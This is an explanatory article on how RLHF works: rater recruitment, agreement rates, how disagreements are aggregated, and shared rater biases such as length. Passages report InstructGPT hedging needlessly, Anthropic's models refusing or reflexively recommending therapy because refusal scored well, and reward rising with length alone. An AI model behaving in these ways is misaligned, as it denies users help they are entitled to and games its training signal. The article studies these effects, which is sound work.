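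The reward model resembles a critic's stand-in. Suppose a theatre can't get a critic to attend every rehearsal, so it hires someone who has studied the critic's past verdicts. The theatre then rewrites the play until this person approves. The play probably improves at first, but it may end up with scenes that only the stand-in would like. Of all these comparisons, this one best explains why scores can rise while quality falls. It is misleading if it suggests a single critic with consistent taste, because a reward model learns from the pooled choices of many raters. The word "critic" can also cause confusion, because in reinforcement learning it refers to the value function, not the reward model.

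A popular cartoon shows the pretrained model as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories, and RLHF as a small smiling mask on it. The mask's small size has some basis, since InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage took less than 2 percent as much computation as GPT-3's pretraining. Lambert cites a similar comparison from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, in which learning from unlabelled data is the bulk of a cake and reinforcement learning is the cherry on top.

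The mask metaphor also fits because old behaviour can reappear. Under the ideal solution given earlier, training can make a response extremely rare but never impossible, so an unusual prompt may still bring it out.

RLHF changes the same weights that pretraining set and leaves no inner part of the model untouched, so it differs from a mask, which is separate from the face behind it and can come off. Rare, unpleasant responses are not enough to show that the model has a hidden character with plans of its own. The mask comparison also understates how much RLHF changes behaviour, given how strongly raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3.

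Press accounts sometimes exaggerate the effect of RLHF. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's "secret ingredient" may be holding back LLM capabilities* describes RLHF as the ingredient that made ChatGPT "so understanding, obedient, natural". RLHF made helpful answers much more common, but the model learned to write natural sentences mostly from pretraining.

### In about a hundred words

For someone new to the subject, an accurate explanation could run as follows:

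A language model first learns from a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. Developers then pay people to compare some of its answers and record which ones they prefer. A second model learns from these choices to predict how people would judge other answers. The language model writes new answers, the second model scores them, and a program adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Nobody explains to the language model what was wrong, and it never receives the scores as text. It stops changing when training ends, unless the developers train it again, so a user's click has no immediate effect on it.

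## Who are the raters, and how much rests on a few of them?

Anthropic got most of its early data from even fewer people than the 40 or so contractors who judged responses for OpenAI's InstructGPT. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that roughly 20 workers had produced about 80 percent of the data when Anthropic reviewed its workforce. The table compares these two projects with OpenAI's earlier work on summaries.

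| | OpenAI's summaries (2020) | InstructGPT (2022) | Anthropic's assistant (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | At least 21 | About 40 | About 20 did most of the work |
| Recruited through | Upwork, Scale AI, Lionbridge | Upwork, Scale AI | Amazon Mechanical Turk, Upwork |
| Chosen for | Speed and agreement with the researchers | Agreement with the researchers, handling of sensitive text | Quality and variety of their writing |
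| Where from | 45% American, 30% Filipino in a survey | Mostly the United States or Southeast Asia | United States (Mechanical Turk workers) |
| People judging each item | Usually one | Usually one | One |
| Raters agreed with each other | 72% | 72.6 ± 1.5% | – |
| Raters agreed with researchers | 73 to 77% | About 75% expected at hiring | About 63% |

Upwork is a website for hiring freelancers, Scale AI and Lionbridge supply workers who label data, and Mechanical Turk pays people for small online tasks. The first column comes from a voluntary survey that 21 people answered, so it gives only a minimum number of raters.

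With so few raters, each one has a lot of influence. InstructGPT's 33,207 training rankings average about 830 per rater. Anthropic's dataset grew to about 162,000 comparisons, and if the 20 busiest workers still made 80 percent of them, each made about 6,500 on average, or 4 percent of the reward model's training data.

Anthropic's workers also wrote the prompts. They chatted with the model and chose one of two replies at each turn to continue with, so the busiest workers chose the topics of much of the data. For the reinforcement learning stage, a language model wrote another 369,000 prompts, using about ten good human-written ones at a time as examples.

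Of the 19 InstructGPT raters who answered an anonymous survey, about three quarters were under 35, none was 65 or older, and nine in ten had a university degree. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22 percent (four people) each, and American, at 17 percent (three people). All but two of the 19 agreed that the pay was fair.

### Choosing raters who agree with the researchers

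OpenAI had reason to supervise its raters closely, because raters had liked the copied sentences in Ziegler and colleagues' summaries, but the researchers thought the summaries were fairly poor.

Stiennon and colleagues put new raters through paid training. The raters judged a shared set of summaries, and for some pairs they saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the raters who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers' choices often enough. They paid by the hour rather than per comparison. After training, 10 to 20 percent of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, which let the researchers track agreement and dismiss the weakest performers.

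Candidates to be raters for InstructGPT flagged sensitive text, ranked responses and wrote answers to delicate prompts. Ouyang and colleagues did the flagging and ranking themselves, and looked for candidates whose answers matched theirs about 75 percent of the time. They also wanted a team that could recognise offensive speech about many groups. They couldn't legally hire by demographic group, so they asked candidates which topics and cultures they felt able to judge.

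Anthropic, by contrast, spot-checked workers' writing and did not filter them by agreement. Its researchers guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also judge well. When they later checked about 320 comparisons, workers and researchers agreed on only about 63 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The researchers suspected that this sample was unusually hard, because their reward model also did worse on it than on the rest of the test data.

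Low agreement may harm training less than one might expect. Anthropic's largest reward model learned from the workers' choices, yet it agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did. This is probably because a reward model fits what many judgements have in common, so individual mistakes partly cancel out. When Stiennon and colleagues left out the raters with the poorest agreement, their reward model didn't improve. Judgements that raters had marked as unsure were also worth keeping.

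### What an agreement rate measures

An agreement rate of 72 percent can come about in different ways. Suppose each rater has an 83 percent chance of picking the more popular response in every pair. Two raters then agree when both pick it or both pick the other one, which happens 0.83² + 0.17² ≈ 72 percent of the time. The rate would also be 72 percent if all raters agreed on 44 percent of pairs and chose at random on the rest.

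In the first case, asking more people helps. The majority of three raters would pick the more popular response 92 percent of the time. A researcher also picks it 83 percent of the time, so the two would agree in 78 percent of cases. In the second case, a majority vote would change nothing. Stiennon and colleagues tested this on pairs that several people had judged, and taking the majority of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent. That is much closer to the first case, so a good part of the disagreement was probably individual error or taste that more raters would have averaged out. The researchers still collected one judgement for most pairs because they wanted as many pairs as possible.

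The rate of agreement also depends on which responses people compare. In the summaries project, it ranged from about 65 percent, for the least proficient raters and the hardest pairs, to about 85 percent, for the best raters and the easiest pairs. The hardest pairs each contained two summaries from the same trained model. Agreement can therefore fall as models improve, even if the raters are just as careful. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that as Meta's chat model improved, the share of pairs that raters called "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply.

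It is hard to rank projects by their agreement rates because some raters may have had easier pairs to judge. InstructGPT's unscreened second group of raters agreed with each other 77.3 percent of the time, more than the screened group did. In *TaP* (2025), a study of automatically generated preference data, human raters agreed close to 80 percent of the time on 300 samples. Neither figure is enough to show that these raters were better than InstructGPT's screened group.

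### Would 40 other people have chosen differently?

Ouyang and colleagues say they kept the team small because it is easier to stay in close contact with a few people who do the work full-time. Most comparisons were judged by only one rater each because of the cost. How much this matters depends on how differently another team would have chosen.

In the experiment with five groups of raters described earlier, the reward models predicted preferences with 72.4 ± 0.4 percent accuracy for raters whose rankings were used in training and 69.6 ± 0.9 percent for other raters. Replacing some members of the team with others hired in the same way would therefore probably have changed the reward model only a little.

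This accuracy doesn't show that the public would agree with the team. All five groups had passed the same screening, which favoured people who already agreed with OpenAI's researchers. They had also read the same instructions and could question the same researchers in a shared chat room. If the screening had excluded everyone who disliked a certain style of answer, no group would have included such a person, and the accuracy would have looked just as good.

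The accuracy is also an average over mostly uncontroversial requests. Only 7.7 percent of the training prompts for the rankings asked for opinions, and 1.1 percent asked for a moral judgement. If a reward model did no better than guessing at predicting new raters' choices on the moral questions, its overall accuracy would fall by about 0.25 points, well within the margin of error. Guessing on all the requests for opinions would lower it by about 1.7 points, less than the drop the researchers measured.

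These percentages suggest, though, that a small team is adequate for much of the work. Most of OpenAI's customers wanted text written, ideas suggested or questions answered. People from many backgrounds would probably agree that a summary with invented facts is worse than an accurate one. The choice of raters matters more when the request is about politics, religion or manners, and a team of 40 can easily lack a common point of view on these subjects.

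Ouyang and colleagues write that their method fits GPT-3 to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their raters and themselves, and that more work is needed on broader groups of users. Later studies have recruited much wider pools of raters to see how much their preferences differ.

### Who writes the instructions?

Raters follow written instructions as well as their own taste, and an even smaller group writes those instructions. The InstructGPT paper has 20 authors, half the number of raters, and the paper on summaries has nine, four of whom also worked on InstructGPT. Probably not all of these authors worked on the instructions.

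Stiennon and colleagues wanted the model to learn their own taste in summaries. They define the task as producing summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments", and say they hired raters because they couldn't make enough comparisons themselves. Their instructions list six qualities, roughly in order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style.

Accuracy is only third on that list, and the order can decide a close case. In one Reddit post, a woman was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress because her mother had left when she was 14. The first summary said she had doubts about trying on dresses, which she hadn't quite said. The second said she expected to cry and offend her mother-in-law, which was accurate but missed the general point. Four raters chose the first summary and three chose the second. The researchers picked this example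 because it was hard, but it shows that a team that put accuracy first could have preferred the second summary.

The InstructGPT researchers told raters to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. For borderline cases in the evaluation, they told raters to ask themselves which response they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help. That test favours polite, businesslike answers, which may not suit someone who wants a short story.

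Some instructions to the raters had side effects. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there were too many unpredictable factors to say, then listed some possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged partly because they had told raters to reward answers that admit uncertainty. The raters may have applied this too broadly, and the reward model then learned to score hedging highly.

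Anthropic gave its workers much more freedom and mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. But the researchers still chose what to ask. When workers tried to provoke harmful replies, they had to pick the more harmful of two, and training then treated the other as the better one. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that this kept each conversation moving in a harmful direction, so the data contained few examples of a thoughtful answer to a harmful request. A model could score well just by refusing. At one stage, many of the trained models told users who expressed any distress to seek therapy or professional help. The researchers partly fixed this by training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help, and they recommended asking workers to pick the best reply in future.

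Here, 20 different workers answering the same question would probably have produced much the same problem. Ouyang and colleagues say the exact effect of instructions and rating screen design still needs study, so it isn't clear whether the choice of raters or instructions matters more.

OpenAI's customers influenced InstructGPT along with the researchers and raters, because most of its ranking prompts came from them. For most of the project, OpenAI picked its customers from a waitlist that had started with its own employees' contacts.

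### Larger teams and less disclosure

Later projects collected many more judgements. Meta gathered over a million comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 weekly batches, adding raters as it went. The average batch contained more comparisons than Stiennon and colleagues released from their whole project. For Llama 3, Meta repeated the process six times, collecting new judgements each time. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta also checked the quality of the data and sent its raters feedback, so the raters kept learning what the researchers wanted.

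Google has thousands of quality raters who help test and improve its search and AI results, according to *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026). Academic researchers have also used large groups, such as the 227 crowdworkers who worked on MultiPref.

Companies seldom describe their current raters in as much detail as OpenAI described the InstructGPT team. Much of what is known about OpenAI's recent practice comes from leaked documents. In September 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and judge the chatbot's answers (Cox, *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, 2026). Project Lily is OpenAI's internal name for the work.

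According to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, a reviewer reads part of a conversation, from which software has tried to remove personal details, and summarises what the user was trying to do. The reviewer then criticises several versions of ChatGPT's answer and marks each from 1 to 7. The reviewer also sees a summary of the user's past chats, which may help them work out what the user wanted. InstructGPT's raters usually had only the prompt, and marked 7.9 percent of the training prompts used for rankings as ambiguous.

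The reviewers mainly judge whether an answer addresses the question and its tone. OpenAI wants fewer emojis, less flattery and less "AI-speak". According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, ChatGPT may say it found some information but may not claim personal experience, for instance as a chef. Reviewers flag obvious mistakes but don't otherwise grade factual accuracy, which other people or programs presumably check.

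One reviewer told 404 Media that the work paid more than $50 an hour and was very repetitive, and that the guidelines changed often and sometimes contradicted each other. This is one person's account, but changing guidelines would affect the marks. If OpenAI told reviewers in March to take off two points for emojis, an answer with emojis that would have earned 6 in February would earn 4. Anyone who pooled the marks from both months would have to allow for the change.

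Raters' standards can also shift without new instructions, as raters gain experience or new ones join. To check for this, Stiennon and colleagues included comparisons between a summary from their imitation-trained model and one written by a person in most batches. A change in how often raters preferred the model's summary would probably have meant that their standards had shifted, but that rate stayed roughly constant.

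How the Project Lily marks enter training isn't public. According to *OpenAI angajează contractori pentru a citi conversațiile reale ale utilizatorilor ChatGPT*, a Romanian-language report by Point.md, the leaked material doesn't specify which model OpenAI is training in this way. The company could train a reward model on the marks directly, or it could turn them into comparisons by treating a 6 as better than a 4. We can't tell which from the scale, since OpenAI left the InstructGPT raters' marks from 1 to 7 out of the reward model's training. Without knowing how the marks are used, no one outside the company can estimate how much influence a single reviewer has.

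### Workers who label harmful text

News stories about the people behind ChatGPT sometimes confuse raters with workers who did other jobs. In January 2023, TIME magazine reported that workers in Kenya had been paid less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI. OpenAI used the labels to train a filter to detect harmful text. These workers didn't rank a chatbot's answers, so they weren't raters in the sense used here.

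A filter's labels help decide which text a system blocks or removes, whereas comparisons of answers affect how the model writes everything, including harmless text. Labelling harmful text can also be much more distressing than comparing answers, because the worker has to read it all day. The pay of a Project Lily reviewer in North America is therefore weak evidence of what people earn for labelling harmful text, or of what raters earn in other countries.

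### Users as raters

Project Lily uses conversations from ChatGPT users, who often don't realise that a person may read them. The setting that allows this is on by default for OpenAI's Free, Plus and Pro plans and off by default for its business and education plans. Users can switch it off, but according to IBTimes Australia, their earlier conversations can still be reviewed. Anthropic told 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models, but only for users who have opted in.

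Users can supply the judgements too, by clicking a thumbs up or down or by choosing between two answers a chatbot shows side by side. They are unpaid, and there are far more of them than any company could hire. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes collecting comparisons from users because the expense of full-time raters limits how much data they can provide.

A user also knows what they meant by the question, which a hired rater has to guess. But a user gets no training or instructions, may click without reading both answers, and may not know enough to spot a mistake. The users who click may also differ from those who don't, so having more raters doesn't guarantee a representative group. A few enthusiastic users could have as much influence as Anthropic's busiest workers unless the developer limits how many judgements it takes from each person.

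*Users as Annotators* proposes using a statistical model of how users choose to estimate the quality of their judgements, so that developers can filter out careless clicks. The two answers a user compares come from different language models, which makes carelessness easier to detect. If one language model is clearly stronger, a careful user should pick its answers more than half the time, while someone clicking at random would pick each model's answers about equally often. However, a careful user with unusual preferences might also pick the weaker model's answers half the time. A filter that relied only on this signal would remove that person's judgements too, and the remaining data would again come from people who mostly agree with one another.

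## What does the model learn when raters disagree?

Whether developers should keep a dissenting judgement depends on why the rater dissented. The rater may have clicked carelessly, or the prompt may have two reasonable readings. One rater may like short answers and another long ones, or they may disagree about whether a chatbot should answer the question at all. Better supervision reduces carelessness and clearer prompts reduce ambiguity, but differences of taste and value remain. The training data usually show which answer each rater chose, but not why.

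### Why raters disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. The researchers counted a pair as divided if raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. They found that 39 percent of MultiPref's pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2's were divided. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and recorded the likely causes of disagreement.

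| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Limits of what the model can do | 4% | 4% |
| One response refuses, the other complies | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
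| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to more than 100 percent because raters can disagree about a pair for several reasons. Differences of taste, especially about length, are the most common. Differences in values appear mainly in the rows on safety and refusals, which are almost empty for HelpSteer2, so the share of disagreements they cause depends heavily on which prompts the raters see.

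These percentages are rough because they come from small samples, and three of the researchers agreed only moderately when they classified the same 100 pairs. The list also has no category for careless clicks. "Errors" refers to mistakes in the responses, which some raters miss or consider unimportant. If a rater chose at random between a long response and a short one, someone reading the pair later would probably attribute the disagreement to length. The study therefore shows that most disagreements have a sensible explanation, but not that the raters chose for those reasons.

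*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some raters have no preference to record. It cites a 1964 study by Philip Converse, in which people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly random answers. A rater choosing between two replies to a routine greeting may likewise have no preference.

When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from a set of judgements about harm, the majority verdict changed for 18.6 percent of prompts and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing any raters would change some close verdicts, but such a large shift in the average suggests that the inconsistent raters leaned in one direction. The researchers accept that people often have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

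Consistency checks can miss differences in how raters interpret the instructions. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, and each may apply that meaning consistently. In that case, clearer instructions would help more than a separate model for each rater.

### The ceiling on accuracy

Disagreement limits how well a reward model can predict any one rater's choices. InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time. If every rater independently picks the more popular response with the same probability, that probability is about 84 percent, by the calculation in the previous section. Even a reward model that always predicted the majority's choice would then match a single rater only about 84 percent of the time.

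The highest possible accuracy may be even lower. If all raters instead agreed on some pairs and split evenly on the rest, a perfect reward model would match a single rater only 73 percent of the time. InstructGPT's reward models matched the raters whose rankings they were trained on 72.4 percent of the time. Depending on how the disagreement was spread over the pairs, they could have improved by about 12 percentage points or hardly at all.

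A good reward model should give two responses similar scores when raters are divided. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained one on the HelpSteer2 dataset to predict ratings from 1 to 5. Its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 when raters agreed on a winner. They still differed by 1.34 when some raters strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other, and by 0.86 when most raters saw a tie.

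When raters disagree, a language model trained on scores based on their judgements can learn to favour one side's answer almost as strongly as if everyone had agreed. One reason is that developers often reduce several judgements to a majority vote before training, which gives a vote of 3 to 2 the same label as a vote of 5 to 0. But training on every judgement separately didn't solve the problem.

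### One prolific rater

Suppose ten raters compare three responses. Nine prefer A to B and B to C, and together supply 60 percent of the labels. The tenth prefers B to C and C to A, and works fast enough to supply the other 40 percent. The raters judge all three pairs equally often and make no mistakes.

The Bradley–Terry scores that fit these labels best are 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C.

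| Comparison | Share of labels | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B | 60% | 42% |
| A preferred to C | 60% | 78% |
| B preferred to C | 100% | 82% |

The reward model ranks B above A, although nine of the ten raters prefer A. If the language model starts out equally likely to write each response and β is 0.1, the ideal solution makes B about 21 times as probable as A.

No set of scores fits all three percentages, so training stops where the upward and downward pushes on each response's score cancel. At that point, the reward model predicts the same number of wins for each response as raters actually gave it, so the response with the most wins gets the highest score. That response is B, which wins 70 percent of its comparisons overall (40 percent against A and all of them against C). A wins 60 percent and C wins 20 percent.

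This is the same as an election rule called the Borda count. With three candidates, each ballot gives two points to the voter's first choice, one to the second and none to the last. If the shares of the labels were shares of the ballots, A would average 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points per ballot, B would average 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4, and C would average 0.4. Dividing by two gives the win rates above. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the match holds beyond this example if raters judge all pairs equally often, comparisons are unlimited, and the reward model can give any response any score. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO also follows the Borda count.

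If all ten raters supplied the same number of labels, A would win 90 percent of its comparisons and B 55 percent. B takes the lead once the tenth rater supplies more than a third of the labels. Even with equal workloads, B would come first if four of the ten raters held the tenth rater's opinion, although the other six preferred A. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that the Borda count can fail to pick an option that beats every other one head to head.

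The result also depends on C, which is nobody's favourite. If developers had left C out, A would have beaten B by 60 percent to 40. A would also have come first if they had drawn C less than a fifth of the time when choosing responses to compare. Shirali and colleagues give an example in which raising a third response's share of the data from 2 to 4 percent reverses the order of the other two. Collecting more data in the same proportions wouldn't change this.

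A similar effect appears in data from a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. Respondents chose one of four answers, ranging from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The Borda count ranked the third answer first, although it was the second or third preference of Republicans, Democrats and people who named neither party. Modestly changing how often each answer appeared in the simulated comparisons changed the winner.

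In the example with ten raters, B may be the right choice. Nobody puts it last, and the nine may prefer A only slightly while the tenth strongly dislikes A. The Borda count can also err by siding with the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that gives advice about applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. The chatbot learns to leave them out, which saves most users a little time but deprives a few of information they badly need. Like Whitfill and Slocum, the researchers prove that comparisons alone can't always identify the best option, which in their case means the response with the highest average value to people.

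Raters could also exploit the rule. If the nine falsely said that they preferred C to B, the win rates would be 60 percent for A, 50 for C and 40 for B, so A would come first. Hired raters seldom know enough about each other to try this, but organised groups of users might if developers trained on their clicks.

### What pairs can hide

*A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) describes two raters, one who loves iced coffee and one who prefers it hot. Suppose half of a large population would score iced, lukewarm and hot coffee at 2, 0 and −2, and the other half at −2, 0 and 2. If developers pool one comparison from each person, every pair splits 50–50, as if nobody cared about the temperature. A reward model would give all three coffees the same score, including the lukewarm one that hardly anyone wants.

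In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) use the same kind of symmetry to prove that single comparisons can't reveal hidden groups, no matter how many people take part. The groups can be detected if each person picks a favourite from three options. In the coffee example, 44 percent would pick iced, 44 percent hot and 12 percent lukewarm, whereas each would get 33 percent if nobody had a preference. The general result assumes that the score a person gives a response is a weighted sum of known features, such as relevance and style, and that the responses vary enough.

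InstructGPT's raters ranked at least four responses at a time, so their rankings contained this kind of information. Splitting a ranking into pairs discards that information, because the loss then depends only on how often each response beat each of the others.

Recording who made each judgement also helps. In the coffee example, if the same person compared hot with lukewarm coffee twice, the two answers would match 79 percent of the time, but only 50 percent if nobody had a preference. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of judgements from the same person to correct the DPO loss, though only approximately.

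*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proves that choices and response times together can reveal a population's average preference even when raters are anonymous, provided that everyone is equally cautious before deciding. That is a strong assumption, and response times did little to improve Kaufmann and colleagues' reward model when they tried them on MultiPref. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) notes that forcing people to choose also hides indifference. A "no preference" option would give developers more information.

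### Does it matter whom developers ask?

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues built the PRISM dataset to study this question (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the responses on a slider. They encouraged participants to discuss their values and controversial subjects. People from different backgrounds often asked much the same thing, such as whether God exists, but preferred different answers.

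The ranking of the models depended on who took part. Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, and a Llama model ranked seven places lower among those in Asia. The choice of best model among the top ten also varied considerably between random samples of 100 people. Some of that variation probably arose because each person usually contributed only six conversations, whereas InstructGPT's 40 raters each ranked responses to hundreds of prompts.

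Kirk and colleagues also simulated small groups choosing one model for everyone. They drew groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the representative US sample, let each group pick its highest-rated model, and checked how the whole sample had rated that model. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that the population liked less. All-male groups also tended to choose worse for the population than mixed groups did. Groups of 100 white participants chose slightly better for the population than representative groups did, but worse for non-white participants, which the overall average hid. Because people chose between finished models, these simulations don't show how much a model would change if different people supplied its training data.

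Asking a wider range of people helps only if the responses differ in ways they care about. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) at Meta surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between responses written to reflect different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning, and their choices varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their responses leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Only 41 percent of the participants' preference scores fell within the range covered by the models' responses.

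A grieving person who would like a reply that draws on their faith can't express that preference by choosing among four secular replies. When the models each wrote four responses independently, an average of only 15 percent of these sets included one with traditional values. Asking a model to write four responses together "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60 percent.

The more varied responses also made training more effective. Models trained to favour a particular set of values barely changed when they learned from ordinary responses, but when they learned from the varied ones, they beat the original models about 70 to 90 percent of the time. GPT-4o both chose the preferred responses and judged the results, so the experiment shows that varied responses help models learn such preferences, but it doesn't measure how well a model would learn them from people.

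The researchers then used this method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 paid raters. At least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so the dataset shows how opinions differ on the same prompt.

### Remedies and their costs

Collecting more judgements of each pair works best when raters disagree because of carelessness. With three raters per pair, the same budget covers a third as many pairs, but that may not matter much. Under Aouad and colleagues' rule of diminishing returns, going from 30,000 pairs to 10,000 would reduce the possible gain by only about 5 percent. On questions of value, a majority vote would remove the minority's opinion from the data. Developers can avoid this by keeping the share of raters who chose each response and training the reward model to predict it, for example 67 percent when two of three raters prefer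 a response.

Giving every rater equal weight would put A first in the example with ten raters. It would also increase random error, because the fast rater's many labels would count for little. With 1,000 labels, the weighted data would be about as noisy as 730 equally weighted labels. Weights can also correct for a group that is under-represented among the raters, but developers then have to decide which groups to adjust for.

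A reward model can also predict a range of scores for each response rather than a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on Anthropic's data, in which raters judged some comparisons on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1 percent of these prompts. Using the bottom end of each response's range lowered this to 13.4 percent, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell from 68.2 to 66.2 percent. The method works because an answer that is helpful but harmful gets a wide range, so the bottom end is low. It would presumably also lower the score of any answer that a minority strongly dislikes, even if most people want it.

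Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that reward models of this kind were better than ordinary ones at recognising pairs on which raters disagreed. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) develops the idea using four datasets with several judgements per pair, which most large datasets lack.

Developers could instead train a separate model for each group of raters. Chidambaram and colleagues do this without being told who belongs to which group. Suppose the current model for group 1 gives each of a rater's three choices a probability of 0.8, and the model for group 2 gives each 0.4. If the groups are equally large, the rater belongs to group 1 with probability 0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.4³), or 89 percent. The program then retrains both models, giving the rater's comparisons a weight of 0.89 for group 1 and 0.11 for group 2, and repeats the process.

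This requires a copy of the language model for every group, and developers have to choose the number of groups. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) tests a related method on 60 simulated raters, divided in advance into those who like concise, detailed or technical answers, but real people may not divide so neatly.

Developers who want a single model still have to combine the groups. Chidambaram and colleagues look for the model that leaves the worst-served group as close as possible to what its own model would have given it. Shirali and colleagues favour the average score across groups. They prove that maximizing the lowest group's score isn't well defined, because adding 10 to all of one group's scores can change which group is lowest without changing any of that group's comparisons. Measuring each group's loss against its own best model avoids that problem,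 since the added constant cancels. Whether to prioritize the average or the worst-served group is a moral decision that developers can't make from the data.

A separate model for each user would avoid combining different people's preferences, but it would require more training and storage, and most people provide little data. The median rater made 67 comparisons in Community Alignment and 19 in PRISM. Ghafouri and colleagues say developers should first check whether a person has stable preferences to learn.

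Other voting rules could replace the Borda count. One rule picks the response that beats every other response head to head, which would be A in the example. But sometimes no response beats all the others, and this rule ignores how strongly people feel. Elections also have a short, fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can write an enormous number of responses and keeps changing during training. *The Sign Estimator* proposes a different way of combining comparisons, arguing that the standard one gives weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

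None of these methods produces a model that everyone likes best. In PRISM's US sample, the most popular model was the top choice only 45 percent of the time when participants compared it with up to three others. That is well above the 25 percent expected by chance, and people who chose another model may have found this one almost as good. The models dated from 2023 and had instructions to keep their answers to 50 words, so the exact figure is weak evidence about current chatbots.

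A single model doesn't have to give everyone the same answer. Many of the disagreements in *Diverging Preferences* were about length, format or the meaning of an unclear prompt, and a user can settle those by asking for a short answer or explaining what they meant. Disagreements about what a chatbot should refuse are harder to settle this way, because developers usually don't let each user decide.

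## What does the model learn when raters make the same mistake?

Asking more people corrects a mistake only if most of them don't make it. Suppose raters choose between a right answer and a wrong one, and each has a 75 percent chance of choosing correctly. If their mistakes are independent, the majority soon becomes reliable as more raters vote. But if the right answer is hedged, the wrong one sounds confident, and 60 percent of raters prefer the wrong one, adding raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

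| Number of raters voting | Majority is right if 75% choose correctly | Majority is right if 40% choose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 40% |
| 5 | 90% | 32% |
| 25 | over 99% | 15% |
| 101 | over 99% | 2% |

A reward model trained on every judgement separately still learns the mistake. If 60% of the judgements favour the wrong answer, the model learns to score it ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, above the right one. With 100 judgements, the plausible range for this gap is 0 to 0.8. With 10,000, it narrows to between 0.37 and 0.45, so the extra judgements only make the wrong order more certain.

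If β is 0.1 and training reaches the ideal solution, a language model that gave the right answer 80 percent of the time before this training would give the wrong answer 94 percent of the time afterwards.

The usual quality checks can't detect a mistake that most raters share. If 90 percent of raters make the same mistake, any two of them agree 82 percent of the time, more often than InstructGPT's raters did. A reward model trained on their choices would also predict their new choices well. These questions have a right answer, unlike questions about values, but finding the mistake requires a source of truth other than the raters.

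### Length

Longer answers are often better because they contain more information, so a preference for length isn't always a mistake. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested how much of RLHF's improvement came from length alone. They trained 7-billion-weight Llama models with PPO on three sets of preferences. In WebGPT, people chose between answers to general questions. In Stack, the preferred answer to a technical question was the one with more upvotes. In RLCD, a program generated a preferred and a rejected response to each prompt taken from Anthropic's existing data.

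| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer response preferred in the data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

For the last row, the researchers compared only responses of similar length. On WebGPT, almost all of the increase in reward disappeared.

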